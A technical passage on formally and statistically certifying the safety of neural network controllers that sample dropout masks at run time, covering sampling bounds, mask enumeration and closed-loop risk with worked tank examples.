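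The smallest example has a dropout rate of 0.5 and the target function max(0, x − 1). Each copy in the network computes 4·z₁·max(0, z₂·x − 1). At x = 2 the target is 1, and a copy outputs 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 requires averaging 300 copies. With dropout off, the same network outputs 0 at x = 2, so a network that is reliable with dropout on can be wrong with it off. The general construction needs a copy for every subset of the weights, so its size grows exponentially with the number of weights. It proves only that such a network exists, and training may never find it.

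Yao (2026), in *Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks*, works out how large the network must be for one random mask to give an error of at most ε at every input simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee has the form of statement (b). For functions of d inputs with n bounded derivatives, the necessary size grows as ε to the power −max(d/n, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With four sensor readings and two bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about four times as many connections.

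The 2 in that exponent comes from dropout, and adding depth doesn't remove it. Even for the straight-line target (1 + x₁)/2, the number of connections into the output must grow as log(1/δ)/ε². Yao's masks switch off individual connections instead of neurons, but the argument also applies to a controller with one output, because each neuron in its last hidden layer has a single outgoing connection.

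These results describe growth rates and are little help in choosing a layer width. At a dropout rate of 0.2, with ε = 0.0004 and δ = 0.001, the lower bound for the straight line is 21 output connections, while Yao's matching construction uses about 56 million.

A cruder argument from the same paper gives a usable minimum layer width. If every neuron in a layer drops out, the command no longer depends on the sensors. With k neurons and a dropout rate of 0.2, this happens with probability 0.2ᵏ, so a controller that must respond to its sensors in all but one pass in a million needs at least nine neurons in every dropout layer.

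Redundancy also makes the spread of outputs across masks less useful as a warning, which in Loquercio and colleagues' account depends on the network being less redundant in rare situations. A network built to give nearly the same output under every mask, at every input, would have almost no spread even in situations it had never seen.

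## Estimating the failure probability by sampling masks

Listing or grouping masks becomes impractical for a controller with hundreds of dropout neurons, but sampling doesn't. The number of masks to draw depends on the precision and confidence level we want, not on how many masks exist, so it is the same for the tank, with 8 masks, as for the drone planner, with 10¹⁵⁴. However, a sampled bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the certificate has to state that chance.

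The scheme of Cardelli and colleagues works with any deterministic verifier:

1. Draw a mask at random, using the deployed controller's dropout rates.
2. Run the verifier on the resulting subnetwork, over the whole set of states X.
3. Count a success if the verifier proves the subnetwork safe.
4. Repeat with n independent masks. The estimate is the number of successes divided by n.

Each draw succeeds with probability p, the probability in statement (b), so the number of successes is binomial. Undecided masks count as failures, as in exact checking, so an incomplete verifier makes the estimate of p too low on average, which is the safe direction.

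### Which statement the samples support

A sample drawn this way supports (b), and therefore also (c). It is much cheaper to pick one state, run the network there under many random masks, and count the safe commands, because each draw takes one pass instead of a proof. But the result is (c) at that state only. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, do this for a simulated car. At each camera image they sample the network's weights and estimate the probability that the steering angle stays close to the chosen one. (They also sample whole driving runs, which is a different use of the same formula.)

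A tester can also draw the state at random. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that samples inputs and accepts networks with internal randomness. PROVERO bounds the share of unsafe draws. Like NNV's probabilistic mode, it covers typical states instead of the worst one, so its bound supports none of the four statements.

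For the tank and the requirement "u is at least 0.5", these choices lead to different numbers:

| Drawn at random | Checked for each draw | Probability of success | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask | every level from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | (b) |
| mask | level 0 | 0.80 | (c) at level 0 |
| mask | level 0.4 | 0.928 | (c) at level 0.4 |
| mask and level | the level drawn | 0.864 | none |

Splitting X into pieces and verifying each sampled mask on every piece gives (c) for all of X, as in exact checking. A single unsafe mask refutes (a), but sampling can never prove it. For (d), averaging sampled commands estimates the mean action at one state at a time.

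### How many masks to draw

Suppose we want the estimate to be within θ of p, except with probability γ. The Chernoff bound guarantees this if

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Cardelli and colleagues use θ = γ = 0.075, which gives 292 masks. They call γ the confidence, but it is the allowed chance that the estimate is off by more than θ, so the confidence level is 92.5%. The bound is cautious, because with 292 masks the tank's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.028 and lands within 0.075 of the true value, 0.64, more than 99% of the time.

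When p is close to 0 or 1, outcomes vary less and fewer samples are enough. A bound by the statistician Pascal Massart takes advantage of this, but its formula contains p, the number we are trying to find. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, get round this by spending part of γ, called α, on a rough confidence interval from a to b for p, and then assuming the value in it that needs the most samples. Cardelli and colleagues adopt the method. If the interval lies below 1/2, the required number is

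n > 2/(9θ²) · ln(2/(γ − α)) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ)

and a similar formula uses a if the interval lies above 1/2. The algorithm updates the interval after every mask and stops when it has drawn enough, or at 292 in any case. With α = 0.05, it needs at most 171 masks once b is 0.1 or less, and at most 181 once a is 0.9 or more. (The two figures differ only because the formulas aren't mirror images. Counting failures instead of successes turns 0.9 into 0.1, so 171 is enough at both ends.) For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, which include the tank's 0.64, the Chernoff number is smaller.

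The saving in samples is larger when the margin is tighter. *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) compares the bounds for θ = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.05. It reports that the Chernoff bound requires 18,445 samples, a sharper bound by Hoeffding 11,276, and the Massart bound 3,283. However, the paper's formula for the Massart bound gives 3,725, and the printed figure appears to come from reversing the sign of θ.

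The repeated updating is a weak point. An ordinary confidence interval is valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but here the stopping point depends on the data. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is unsound in general to check an ordinary interval after every sample and stop once it is narrow enough. The paper accepts the Massart method as sound, but describes it as a two-step method, whereas the published algorithm recomputes its interval after each sample. The practical effect is probably small. In the 2017 tests, with 200 runs for each setting, the error stayed within θ at least 99% of the time, above the 95% target. A designer who wants a proof can draw a small first batch to get the interval, calculate n from it once, and then draw n new masks.

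For most purposes, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution and has guaranteed coverage. For a half-width of θ = 0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires at most 9,701 samples.

### When no mask fails

An estimate within 0.075 is far too coarse for a safety case. A certificate also needs only one side of the interval, an upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose every sampled mask passes. If the true failure probability were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so once that falls below 5% we can rule out q with 95% confidence. The required number of masks is

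n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

or roughly 3/q. The last column uses 3.3 seconds per proof, the fastest average in the comparison of verifiers on aircraft networks:

| Upper limit on failure probability | Masks, all safe | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 16 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.7 hours |
| one in a million | about 3 million | 114 days |

Allowing some masks to fail requires a larger sample. To bound the failure probability at 1%, the designer needs 473 masks if one may fail and 628 if two may fail. The designer has to choose the allowed number of failures before drawing the masks.

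Common software can give badly wrong results when none of the sampled masks causes a failure. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution then has zero width, so after ten safe masks it would put the failure probability at exactly zero. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. Five of eight tools used a sound method when the user sets the sample size, but only two of ten did when the user sets the precision.

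### Confidence and safety are different probabilities

If all 299 sampled masks are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence that a random mask is safe on all of X with probability at least 99%. The 99% is a bound on the controller's probability of being safe, which doesn't depend on the test. The 95% confidence means that a controller with a failure probability above 1% would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

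A certified controller does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being as safe as stated. If a company submits 1,000 controllers, each with a failure probability of 1.1%, about 37 will pass, and all 37 certificates will be false. The proportion of false certificates depends on how many bad controllers people submit, which the test can't measure.

Raising the confidence level also requires far fewer extra masks than lowering the failure limit. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence takes 1,375 masks instead of 299, while lowering the failure limit from 1% to one in a million multiplies the number needed by ten thousand.

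A third probability appears if the verifier itself relies on sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) tightens linear bounds by running the network on random inputs, and its proofs hold with a confidence of at least 99%. If this means that each unsafe subnetwork has at most a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, the bound on the failure probability rises only slightly. The 299 successes then limit the probability of drawing an unsafe mask and catching it to 1%, so the probability of drawing an unsafe mask is at most 1%/0.99, or 1.01%. But part of the paper's guarantee allows a small fraction of inputs to fall outside the bounds, and a dangerous state could be one of them.

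### Reusing masks after tuning the controller

The calculation assumes that the masks are independent of the controller, but tuning can make them dependent. Suppose four of the 299 masks fail. The designer retrains the controller until those four pass, runs the same 299 again, and sees no failures. This result is almost no evidence of safety, because the designer chose the new weights using those masks. With 20 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.5, there are 1,048,576 equally likely masks. In the worst case, the new controller is safe only on the 299 tested, so it fails with probability 99.97% even though the test appears to certify a failure probability of at most 1%. Test software that always starts from the same random seed reuses masks in this way without anyone noticing.

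Drawing fresh masks after every change restores independence, but the 5% error probability must still be divided among the versions. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, which requires 528 masks per version. The same 528 masks can be used for all ten if the designer fixed the weights of every version before drawing them.

Retesting the *same* controller with fresh masks until it passes also makes a false certificate more likely. A controller with a failure probability of exactly 1% passes a 299-mask test about 5% of the time, but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right", and find the same flaw in most earlier work on their own problem, estimating unknown probabilities in models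 of decision-making. A simple fix is to allow a 2.5% chance of a false certificate on the first attempt and halve the allowance on each later one. The first three tests then need 368, 437 and 505 masks, and the total chance of a false certificate stays below 5% however many attempts follow.

Kueffner and colleagues prefer *confidence sequences*, intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the tester can check the interval after each sample and stop at any time. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, though part of the gain came from other improvements.

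PROVERO can stop early because it runs a series of tests against easier thresholds, each needing few samples. It divides the allowed error probability equally among the largest number of tests it could run. Baluta and colleagues calculate that the plain Chernoff approach needs over 55 million samples to decide whether a probability is below 10%, with a margin of 0.1% and 99% confidence. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples if the true probability is 30%.

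### Certifying saved masks and deploying fresh ones

Some designers draw a set of masks once, store them and reuse them at run time. If the controller only uses 50 saved masks, verifying all 50 is a complete proof and needs no confidence level. But if the deployed software draws fresh masks, the 50 verified masks are only a sample, and the failure probability could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

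Relying on a test with fresh masks is also dangerous if the product reuses a fixed set. Suppose such a test shows a failure probability of at most 1%, and the manufacturer then stores 50 new masks in the product. There may be a 39% chance that at least one of them is unsafe, and the controller would use that mask repeatedly. Verifying the 50 stored masks directly would determine whether any are unsafe.

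### Proving the likely masks and sampling the rest

Exact checking works best on likely masks, and sampling can cover the others. As before, A is the probability proved safe and B the probability proved unsafe, so r = 1 − A − B is the probability of the masks left over. If we sample only from the leftover masks and find that at most a share q of their probability is unsafe, the whole controller's failure probability is at most

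B + r · q

so the sampling error shrinks by the factor r. To sample the leftover masks, we can draw masks in the ordinary way and discard those already checked, which costs almost nothing compared with a proof. With mask groups, we can pick an undecided group in proportion to its probability and set its free switches at random.

In the tank example, verifying the controller under just the mask that keeps every unit, which has probability 0.512, reduces the number of samples the Chernoff bound requires for θ = 0.075 from 292 to 70.

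For the controller with 20 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.1, if the 6,196 masks that carry 95.7% of the probability are all safe, another 299 safe masks from the remaining 4.3% limit the total failure probability to 0.043%. But that isn't the cheapest way to divide the work. For a target of 0.1% at 95% confidence, assuming no mask fails, the numbers are:

| Masks proved exactly | Number | Leftover probability | Masks sampled | Total proofs |
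|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| at most 1 neuron off | 21 | 0.608 | 1,821 | 1,842 |
| at most 2 off | 211 | 0.323 | 967 | 1,178 |
| at most 3 off | 1,351 | 0.133 | 397 | 1,748 |
| at most 4 off | 6,196 | 0.043 | 128 | 6,324 |

The best division saves about 60% of the proofs, and far more for a target of one in a million. In that case, proving the 21,700 masks with at most five neurons off and sampling about 33,700 of the rest takes 55,400 proofs. Sampling alone would take three million, more than it would take to prove every mask.

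Jegourel and colleagues (2018) also note that proved limits on p can replace the rough interval in the Massart rule. Because these limits are certain, they use up none of γ. This helps when a tester can run the controller but can't choose its masks. If the tester can choose them, sampling only the remaining masks is much better. With 6,196 masks already proved, estimating p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 3,300 draws from all masks under the Massart rule, but only 35 draws from the remaining masks.

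None of this helps if the most likely masks together have almost no probability, as with the drone planner's 512 neurons, unless a few large groups of masks can be verified.

### Dropout on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues tested their scheme on image classifiers and compared dropout with two other ways of getting random weights. *Variational inference* fits a normal distribution to each weight. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws whole sets of weights by simulating a moving particle, without assuming a shape for their distribution.

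The digit network had one layer of 512 hidden neurons. The traffic-sign network, which distinguished two kinds of sign, had a convolutional layer with 25 filters, a layer of 256 neurons, and about 4.3 million weights in all. The dropout rates, chosen for the best test accuracy, were 0.5 for the digit network, and 0.25 and 0.5 for the two layers of the traffic-sign network.

Cardelli and colleagues used proofs in one test, on a network trained to tell ones from sevens. The network passed if its class probabilities stayed within δ of their original values while a small patch of the image changed by a limited amount. They changed only a patch because the verifier was too slow to handle the whole image. As they varied δ and the size of the change, the estimated probability of passing changed smoothly for HMC and variational inference. For dropout it jumped from 1 to 0, as it would for a network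 with no randomness.

The pattern was similar on 50 images covering all ten digits, where the dropout estimates clustered near 0 and 1 and the HMC estimates lay more in the middle. This test used attacks instead of proofs. Attacks can miss a harmful change to the image, so these estimates can be too high and can't support a certificate. On traffic signs, also tested with attacks, HMC kept the most robustness but was sometimes less accurate than the other methods.

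Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the model's uncertainty, as other researchers had found in tests without attacks. The width of the layer may also matter. If 512 neurons contribute equally to an output at a dropout rate of 0.5, their sum varies between masks by only about 4% of its average. Unless the threshold is close to that average, the output then falls on the same side of it for nearly all masks. Width explains the jumps only in part, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel, which makes the relative variation larger.

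The meaning of "almost deterministic" also depends on the choice of θ = 0.075. If the algorithm uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, it stops after 97 safe masks in a row, which is consistent with a failure probability of 3%. At that rate, a controller that draws a fresh mask 20 times a second could draw an unsafe one about every two seconds.

No later study seems to have repeated this measurement, so the evidence for the jumps in the proof-based test comes from two images. Michelmore and colleagues (2019) used the same three methods on their driving network, but only at single camera images. Masks can agree at one image even if they disagree elsewhere in a set of inputs.

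Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran the closest retest in *Attacking Bayes*. Simple attacks broke all the networks they tested, which were trained with dropout, HMC or one of two kinds of variational inference on digits, clothing and small photographs. They also traced several earlier reports of robust Bayesian networks to programming errors. Their attacks target the average prediction over many sets of weights, whereas Cardelli and colleagues attack each sampled network separately, so the results don't show whether dropout masks agree with each other. But the results weaken the case for HMC as the robust choice. Feng and colleagues also say HMC is in practice limited to a few hundred thousand weights, which casts some doubt on the HMC result for a traffic-sign network more than ten times that size.

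## Random masks in the feedback loop

The certificates so far cover one decision. A controller that acts 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions in an hour, and each one changes the state in which it makes the next. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) note in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that tools that only check a network's outputs over a given set of inputs don't account for this effect.

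A one-step proof applies at the next step only if the plant is then in X, the set of states the proof covers. So a command should count as safe only if it keeps the next state in X. For the tank, where X is the set of levels from 0 to 1, both requirements from earlier sections do this. "No overflow" keeps the level at or below 1 by definition, and "u is at least 0.5" stops the level from rising.

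The risk of failure also depends on how the masks at different steps are related. A fresh mask is independent of the current state, so statement (c) applies again at every step. With a held mask, the current state depends on the same mask that determines the next command. In the ten-neuron controller, each of the 1,024 equally likely masks fails on its own small set of states. If each mask also steers the plant towards the states where it fails, every run with a held mask ends in failure, even though 99.9% of masks are safe at any fixed state. With fresh masks, the risk is at most one in 1,024 per step.

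### One closed-loop check per held mask

If the mask is held for the whole run, the controller is an ordinary deterministic network. A verifier can therefore compute the plant's reachable sets in the usual way, once for each subnetwork. The probability that a run of N steps is safe for every starting state is the total probability of the masks whose reachable sets stay out of the forbidden region throughout the run. This takes 2ᵐ closed-loop checks for m switches. The earlier ways of reducing this number (checking likely masks first, grouping masks, sampling) still apply, except that each check now tests whether a whole run is safe instead of a single command.

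Each check takes more computation than a one-step check and gives looser bounds, because any slack in the set at one step carries into the next. Everett and colleagues compute bounds quickly by solving linear programs and splitting the starting set. They report bounds five times tighter than the previous best method's, in 150 times less computing time, and they handled a linear system with 270 state variables.

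With a held mask, a proof about a single step can be enough. If the mask sends every state in X back into X, a run that starts in X stays there. So a proof of (b) with "keeps the next state in X" as the requirement holds for a run of any length, and the risk doesn't grow with time.

The tank shows both the use and the limits of this shortcut. Starting from a full tank, the masks behave as follows:

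- 1, 1, 1 lowers the level to 0.25 and then to 0.
- 1, 1, 0 lowers it to 0.5 and then to 0.
- 1, 0, 1 brings it to 0.25 and keeps it there.
- 1, 0, 0 brings it to 0.5 and keeps it there.
- The four masks that drop the first neuron cause an overflow at the first step.

A held mask is therefore safe with probability 0.8 over any horizon. The one-step proof of "no overflow" gives the same probability, but the stricter property "u is at least 0.5" gives only 0.64. The difference comes from masks 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, which drain too little when the tank is nearly empty. This is harmless in the loop because the level rises only to 0.25 or 0.5 and stops.

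A mask group can also replace the list. The single check of the group (1, ∗, ∗) that proved 0.8 for one step also proves it for any number of steps, because it shows that the next level stays at or below 0.5. The proof holds even if the free switches change between steps. It is therefore sound for held masks, but in bigger networks the bound can be loose because it includes runs that no single mask produces.

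### Fresh masks and the backward recursion

With fresh masks, a run of N steps uses one of 2ᵐᴺ sequences of masks. For the tank that is 512 sequences after three steps and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ after a hundred. Fortunately, the past affects the future only through the current state, so we can work backwards one step at a time. Let f(x, z) be the state that follows x when the controller draws mask z, and let Vₖ(x) be the probability that the plant stays safe for k more steps from x. Then

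V₀(x) = 1 if x is safe, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ₊₁(x) = Σ P(z) · Vₖ(f(x, z)) if x is safe, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all masks. Each step of the recursion costs 2ᵐ terms per state, so the work grows in proportion to N instead of exponentially.

A tank that starts full can only be at level 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 until it overflows, so five numbers per step are enough. The table gives the probability of an overflow, 1 − Vₖ.

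| Current level | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00008 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0024 |
| 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.0218 | 0.0237 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2003 |

From a full tank, the next level is 0.25 with probability 0.64 and 0.5 with probability 0.16, and otherwise the tank overflows. The entry for three steps is therefore

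0.2 + 0.64 × 0.000064 + 0.16 × 0.001856 = 0.2003

The second step adds no risk, because a tank that does not overflow in the first step is at most half full, and no single mask can make a half-full tank overflow.

Over longer runs the two kinds of mask behave very differently:

| Steps | Full start, held mask | Full start, fresh masks | Empty start, held mask | Empty start, fresh masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
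| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2003 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.211 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Neither held masks nor fresh masks are always safer. From an empty tank, a held mask causes an overflow only if it is 0, 0, 0, which fills the tank in three steps, or 0, 0, 1, which takes five. With fresh masks, the next step usually corrects a bad draw, so they are safer for about the first 300 steps. After that, held masks are safer, because fresh masks keep adding risk at every step, about one in 7,300 once the effect of the starting level has worn off.

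### Which kind a real controller uses

The way dropout masks are drawn can differ between training and deployment. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Probabilistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gamboa Higuera, Meger and Dudek (2018) trained controllers for balancing tasks and for a six-legged swimming robot in simulations that a second network had learned from data. They gave the controller a separate dropout mask for each simulated run and kept it fixed throughout the run. On the real system, they drew a new mask at every time step because they found that the extra exploration helped. A proof that assumes a fixed mask would therefore cover the simulated runs but not the real system.

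Consistent dropout, which Hausknecht and Wagener propose for reinforcement learning, differs from a held mask because it draws a new mask at each state. It stores each mask only so that the later training update can use the same one.

How often the mask is resampled can also affect how well a controller learns. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) applies dropout to a learned simulator instead of the controller. Controllers trained with a new mask at every simulated step got more reward in both target environments than those trained with one mask per episode, probably because they trained on far more variants of the simulated world.

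### A sound version on a grid

The recursion is exact for the tank because the level takes only five values. Most plants have a continuous range of states, and then we can divide the safe states into cells and compute one lower bound per cell. For a cell q and a mask z, let f(q, z) be a set that contains every state that can follow from q under z. Interval bounds on the command are enough to compute one. The recursion becomes

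Kₖ₊₁(q) = Σ P(z) · (lowest Kₖ of any cell that f(q, z) touches)

with K₀ = 1 for every cell, and a value of 0 wherever f(q, z) can leave the safe states. Each mask keeps its known probability, but we assume that it sends the plant to the worst cell it can reach. By induction, Kₖ(q) is never higher than Vₖ(x) for any x in q.

Katz and colleagues apply this rule to deterministic aircraft collision-avoidance networks in an environment with random outcomes. Their method requires a finite list of outcomes with known probabilities, and a list of dropout masks meets that requirement.

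Dividing the tank's levels into two cells, one up to 0.5 and one above it, bounds the overflow probability after three steps at 0.2064, close to the exact 0.2003. After a hundred steps the bound is 0.63, far above the exact 0.211, because the recursion treats every level in the lower cell as 0.5 and this error compounds. Four equal cells give the exact 0.2003 after three steps but about 0.225 after a hundred, because the recursion still treats an empty tank as if its level were 0.25. Giving the empty tank its own cell makes every value exact. Under every mask, a fuller tank stays at least as full as an emptier one, so the worst level in a cell is its top, and a full tank can reach the top level of each of these five cells. Few plants allow an exact partition like this. Katz and colleagues reduce the error by splitting any cell in which the network could choose more than one action, and they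 split further in safety-critical regions as the recursion runs.

If there are too many masks to list, the verifier may know only a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper limit for each such transition in systems with Gaussian noise. The limits can add up to more than 1. With two cells for the tank, the limits from the upper cell are

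- 0.2 for an overflow,
- 0.192 for staying in the upper cell,
- 0.928 for moving to the lower cell.

The upper limits total 1.32, because mask 0, 1, 1 counts towards all three. Sun and colleagues correct for this by sorting the destinations from most to least dangerous and assigning probability in that order until the total reaches 1. This gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.192 × 0.2 = 0.238 on the two-step overflow probability, above the exact 0.2. Adding a lower limit of 0.8 for the move to the lower cell, which four masks guarantee, reduces the bound to 0.2. Keeping the masks (or mask groups) separate always gives a bound at least as tight as using ranges, so ranges make sense only when the masks or groups can't be listed.

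Mask groups can be used in each cell, but the masks they leave undecided count as failures at every step. If 0.1% of the probability is undecided in each cell, the bound loosens by nearly 10 percentage points over a hundred steps. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated robot steered by a 32-neuron network. Their bounds always stayed above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, but the gap widened as the horizon grew.

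### What a grid costs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues ran a recursion of this kind for an object that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. The object's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Certifying 50 time steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores.

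In their work the random network models the plant, and the controller is deterministic. They redraw the network's weights at every step instead of keeping one set for the whole run, and note that this is common in the literature. This is a debatable assumption for a plant model, since the physics doesn't change at random between steps, but it accurately describes a controller that samples a new dropout mask at every step.

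The bounds depended strongly on the controller. When Wicker and colleagues trained controllers only to perform well, the certified probability of success averaged about 0.2 over all cells in each of three obstacle layouts, although around 80% of simulated runs succeeded. When they designed controllers to maximise the certified bound, the average was between 0.60 and 0.79, and at least 94% of simulated runs succeeded. The simulated and certified figures aren't fully comparable, because the certified average includes cells that the simulated runs rarely visit. The bounds also loosened as the plant model got deeper, with the average falling from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.76 with two and 0.62 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long to compute.

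### A quick bound without a grid

If every safe command keeps the plant in X, and a fresh mask gives an unsafe command with probability at most δ at every state of X, then the probability of a failure within N steps is at most

N · δ

This is the *union bound*, which needs only a proof of (c) and works for any number of state variables. Because fresh masks are independent, 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ is a slightly tighter bound, but the two are nearly equal when N · δ is small.

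For the tank, δ is 0.2, and after three steps the bounds are 0.6 and 0.488, while the exact failure probability is 0.2003. The bounds are loose because they assume a full tank at every step, but the controller usually empties the tank at once. The union bound therefore suits controllers whose one-step risk is tiny. To keep the chance of a failure below 0.1% over an hour at 20 decisions a second, δ has to be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and confirming that by sampling would take over 200 million safe masks in a row.

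The union bound does not work for held masks with (c), because the current state can then depend on the mask in use, as with the controller that steers towards its own weak spots.

### Runs with no time limit

With fresh masks, the tank eventually overflows with probability 1. The mask 0, 0, 0 raises the level by 0.5, so three of these in a row cause an overflow from any starting level. This happens in any given block of three steps with probability 0.008³, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability of avoiding it tends to 0 as the number of blocks grows. The actual risk is much higher, because other mask sequences also cause an overflow. A tank that starts full has a better than even chance of overflowing within about 3,400 steps.

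The same reasoning applies to any plant that keeps returning to states from which some sequence of masks leads to failure. Each mask has a positive probability, so each finite sequence does too, and after enough returns a failing sequence occurs. For such a plant, a guarantee over unlimited time with fresh masks is possible only if every mask is safe, which is statement (a).

A guarantee below 100% can hold over an unlimited run if the danger passes. Suppose an operator permanently closes the inflow the first time the tank runs empty. A tank that starts full then overflows with probability 0.2007, however long the run. Once the inflow is closed, (a) is true because no mask can raise the level. In general, the plant has to reach a region that no mask can drive it out of, or at least move far enough from danger that the risk per step dies away.

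Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn this into a method for controllers with random weights. They look for a *safe positive invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the plant can't leave under any allowed draw of the weights. If one exists, every run is safe forever. They want certainty because a controller that is safe with probability 99.9% is not good enough if millions of vehicles use it.

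Gaussian weights can take any value, so almost no controller that uses them passes verification unmodified. Lechner and colleagues therefore allow only weights within a chosen distance of their means, and the deployed controller discards any draw outside this range. A second network learns an invariant set, and a solver checks it. When the solver finds a state that escapes the set, the network trains on that state and the solver checks again.

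They tested the method on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. When the weights were random from the second layer on, the largest range they could prove safe was two standard deviations on all three tasks. When all layers were random, it was between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations. The searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on the escaping states, five of the six searches failed.

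For a dropout controller, the counterpart is to discard masks outside a verified group. In the tank, redrawing the mask until the first neuron is on makes an overflow impossible from any level, for any length of run. This also changes the controller, because the first neuron no longer drops out and the average drain becomes 1 + 0.2x instead of 1. A wide controller might need hundreds of switches fixed this way, which would leave little of the dropout.

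### A simulated car on a roundabout

Michelmore and colleagues measured the safety of whole runs for a network trained with dropout. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a modified version of PilotNet, a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA. The network took a greyscale camera image of 64 × 48 pixels and selected its output from steering angles in steps of a tenth. Three layers near the output had dropout, and the training method automatically adjusted their rates to final values of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08.

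They define a controller's safety probability as the probability that the car is in the safe set at every step up to a fixed time limit. On the roundabout, the car had to stay between two boundaries from about 10 metres before the entrance to the first exit. They estimated the probability by simulating complete runs and counting the safe ones. An error margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs.

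The training data came from the simulator's autopilot driving only in clear midday weather. In those conditions, the dropout network was the only one to get a perfect score. In weather it had not seen, it scored 0.87 without rain and 0.58 when the tests included rain. Across all weathers, variational inference scored 0.91 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.766. The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 would result if a third of the runs were in rain and all of those were unsafe. The dropout score therefore depends heavily on the share of test runs in rain, and the car's chance of a safe run in rain may be close to zero.

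The scores don't measure the risk of acting on one random pass either. At each image, the car chose the most likely steering class, a rule that Michelmore and colleagues describe as deterministic. The variation between runs therefore came mainly from the simulated world. A car that drew a single mask at each step might do worse or better.

In another test, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. Its network was trained with variational inference, and the car braked or slowed down when too few of the network's random weight samples agreed with the chosen steering angle. This raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90 in unfamiliar conditions. The steering angle did not depend on the random samples, but the car's speed did, so a proof about this car would have to include the samples.

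### Closed-loop tools and benchmarks

No published method or benchmark seems to exist for closed-loop verification of controllers that keep dropout on. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) describes five tools and 12 benchmarks from the ARCH competition, the field's yearly comparison of tools. In these systems, the command is the output of a feedforward network for a given plant state, a formulation that does not allow for a random mask. One benchmark, a simple model of a car, includes a disturbance but specifies only its limits, not a probability distribution.

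These tools can still check held masks one at a time. One of them, CORA, first simulates random runs to look for a violation and tries a proof only if it finds none. This order would help with masks too, because a simulation takes much less computation than a proof and would quickly eliminate masks like the tank's 0, 0, 0.

In one benchmark, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to avoid a collision for five seconds, deciding every 0.1 seconds. If all 100 neurons had dropout, there would be about 10³⁰ masks to check with one mask held throughout, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ sequences with a new mask drawn at each decision. The backward recursion avoids enumerating the sequences, but it still has to sum over 10³⁰ masks in every cell of a six-dimensional state space.

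## Dropout masks compared with a Bayesian weight posterior

All the safety probabilities so far come from dropout rates that the designer chose. Many people who use Monte Carlo dropout also treat each mask as a plausible version of the trained network, and disagreement between masks as a sign that the training data left the right weights uncertain. If this interpretation were correct, a certificate over masks would also account for the chance that training settled on the wrong weights. Researchers have argued about the interpretation since 2016.

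### Dropout as variational inference

Bayesian statistics starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of weights w by how well those weights predict the data. The result is the weight posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

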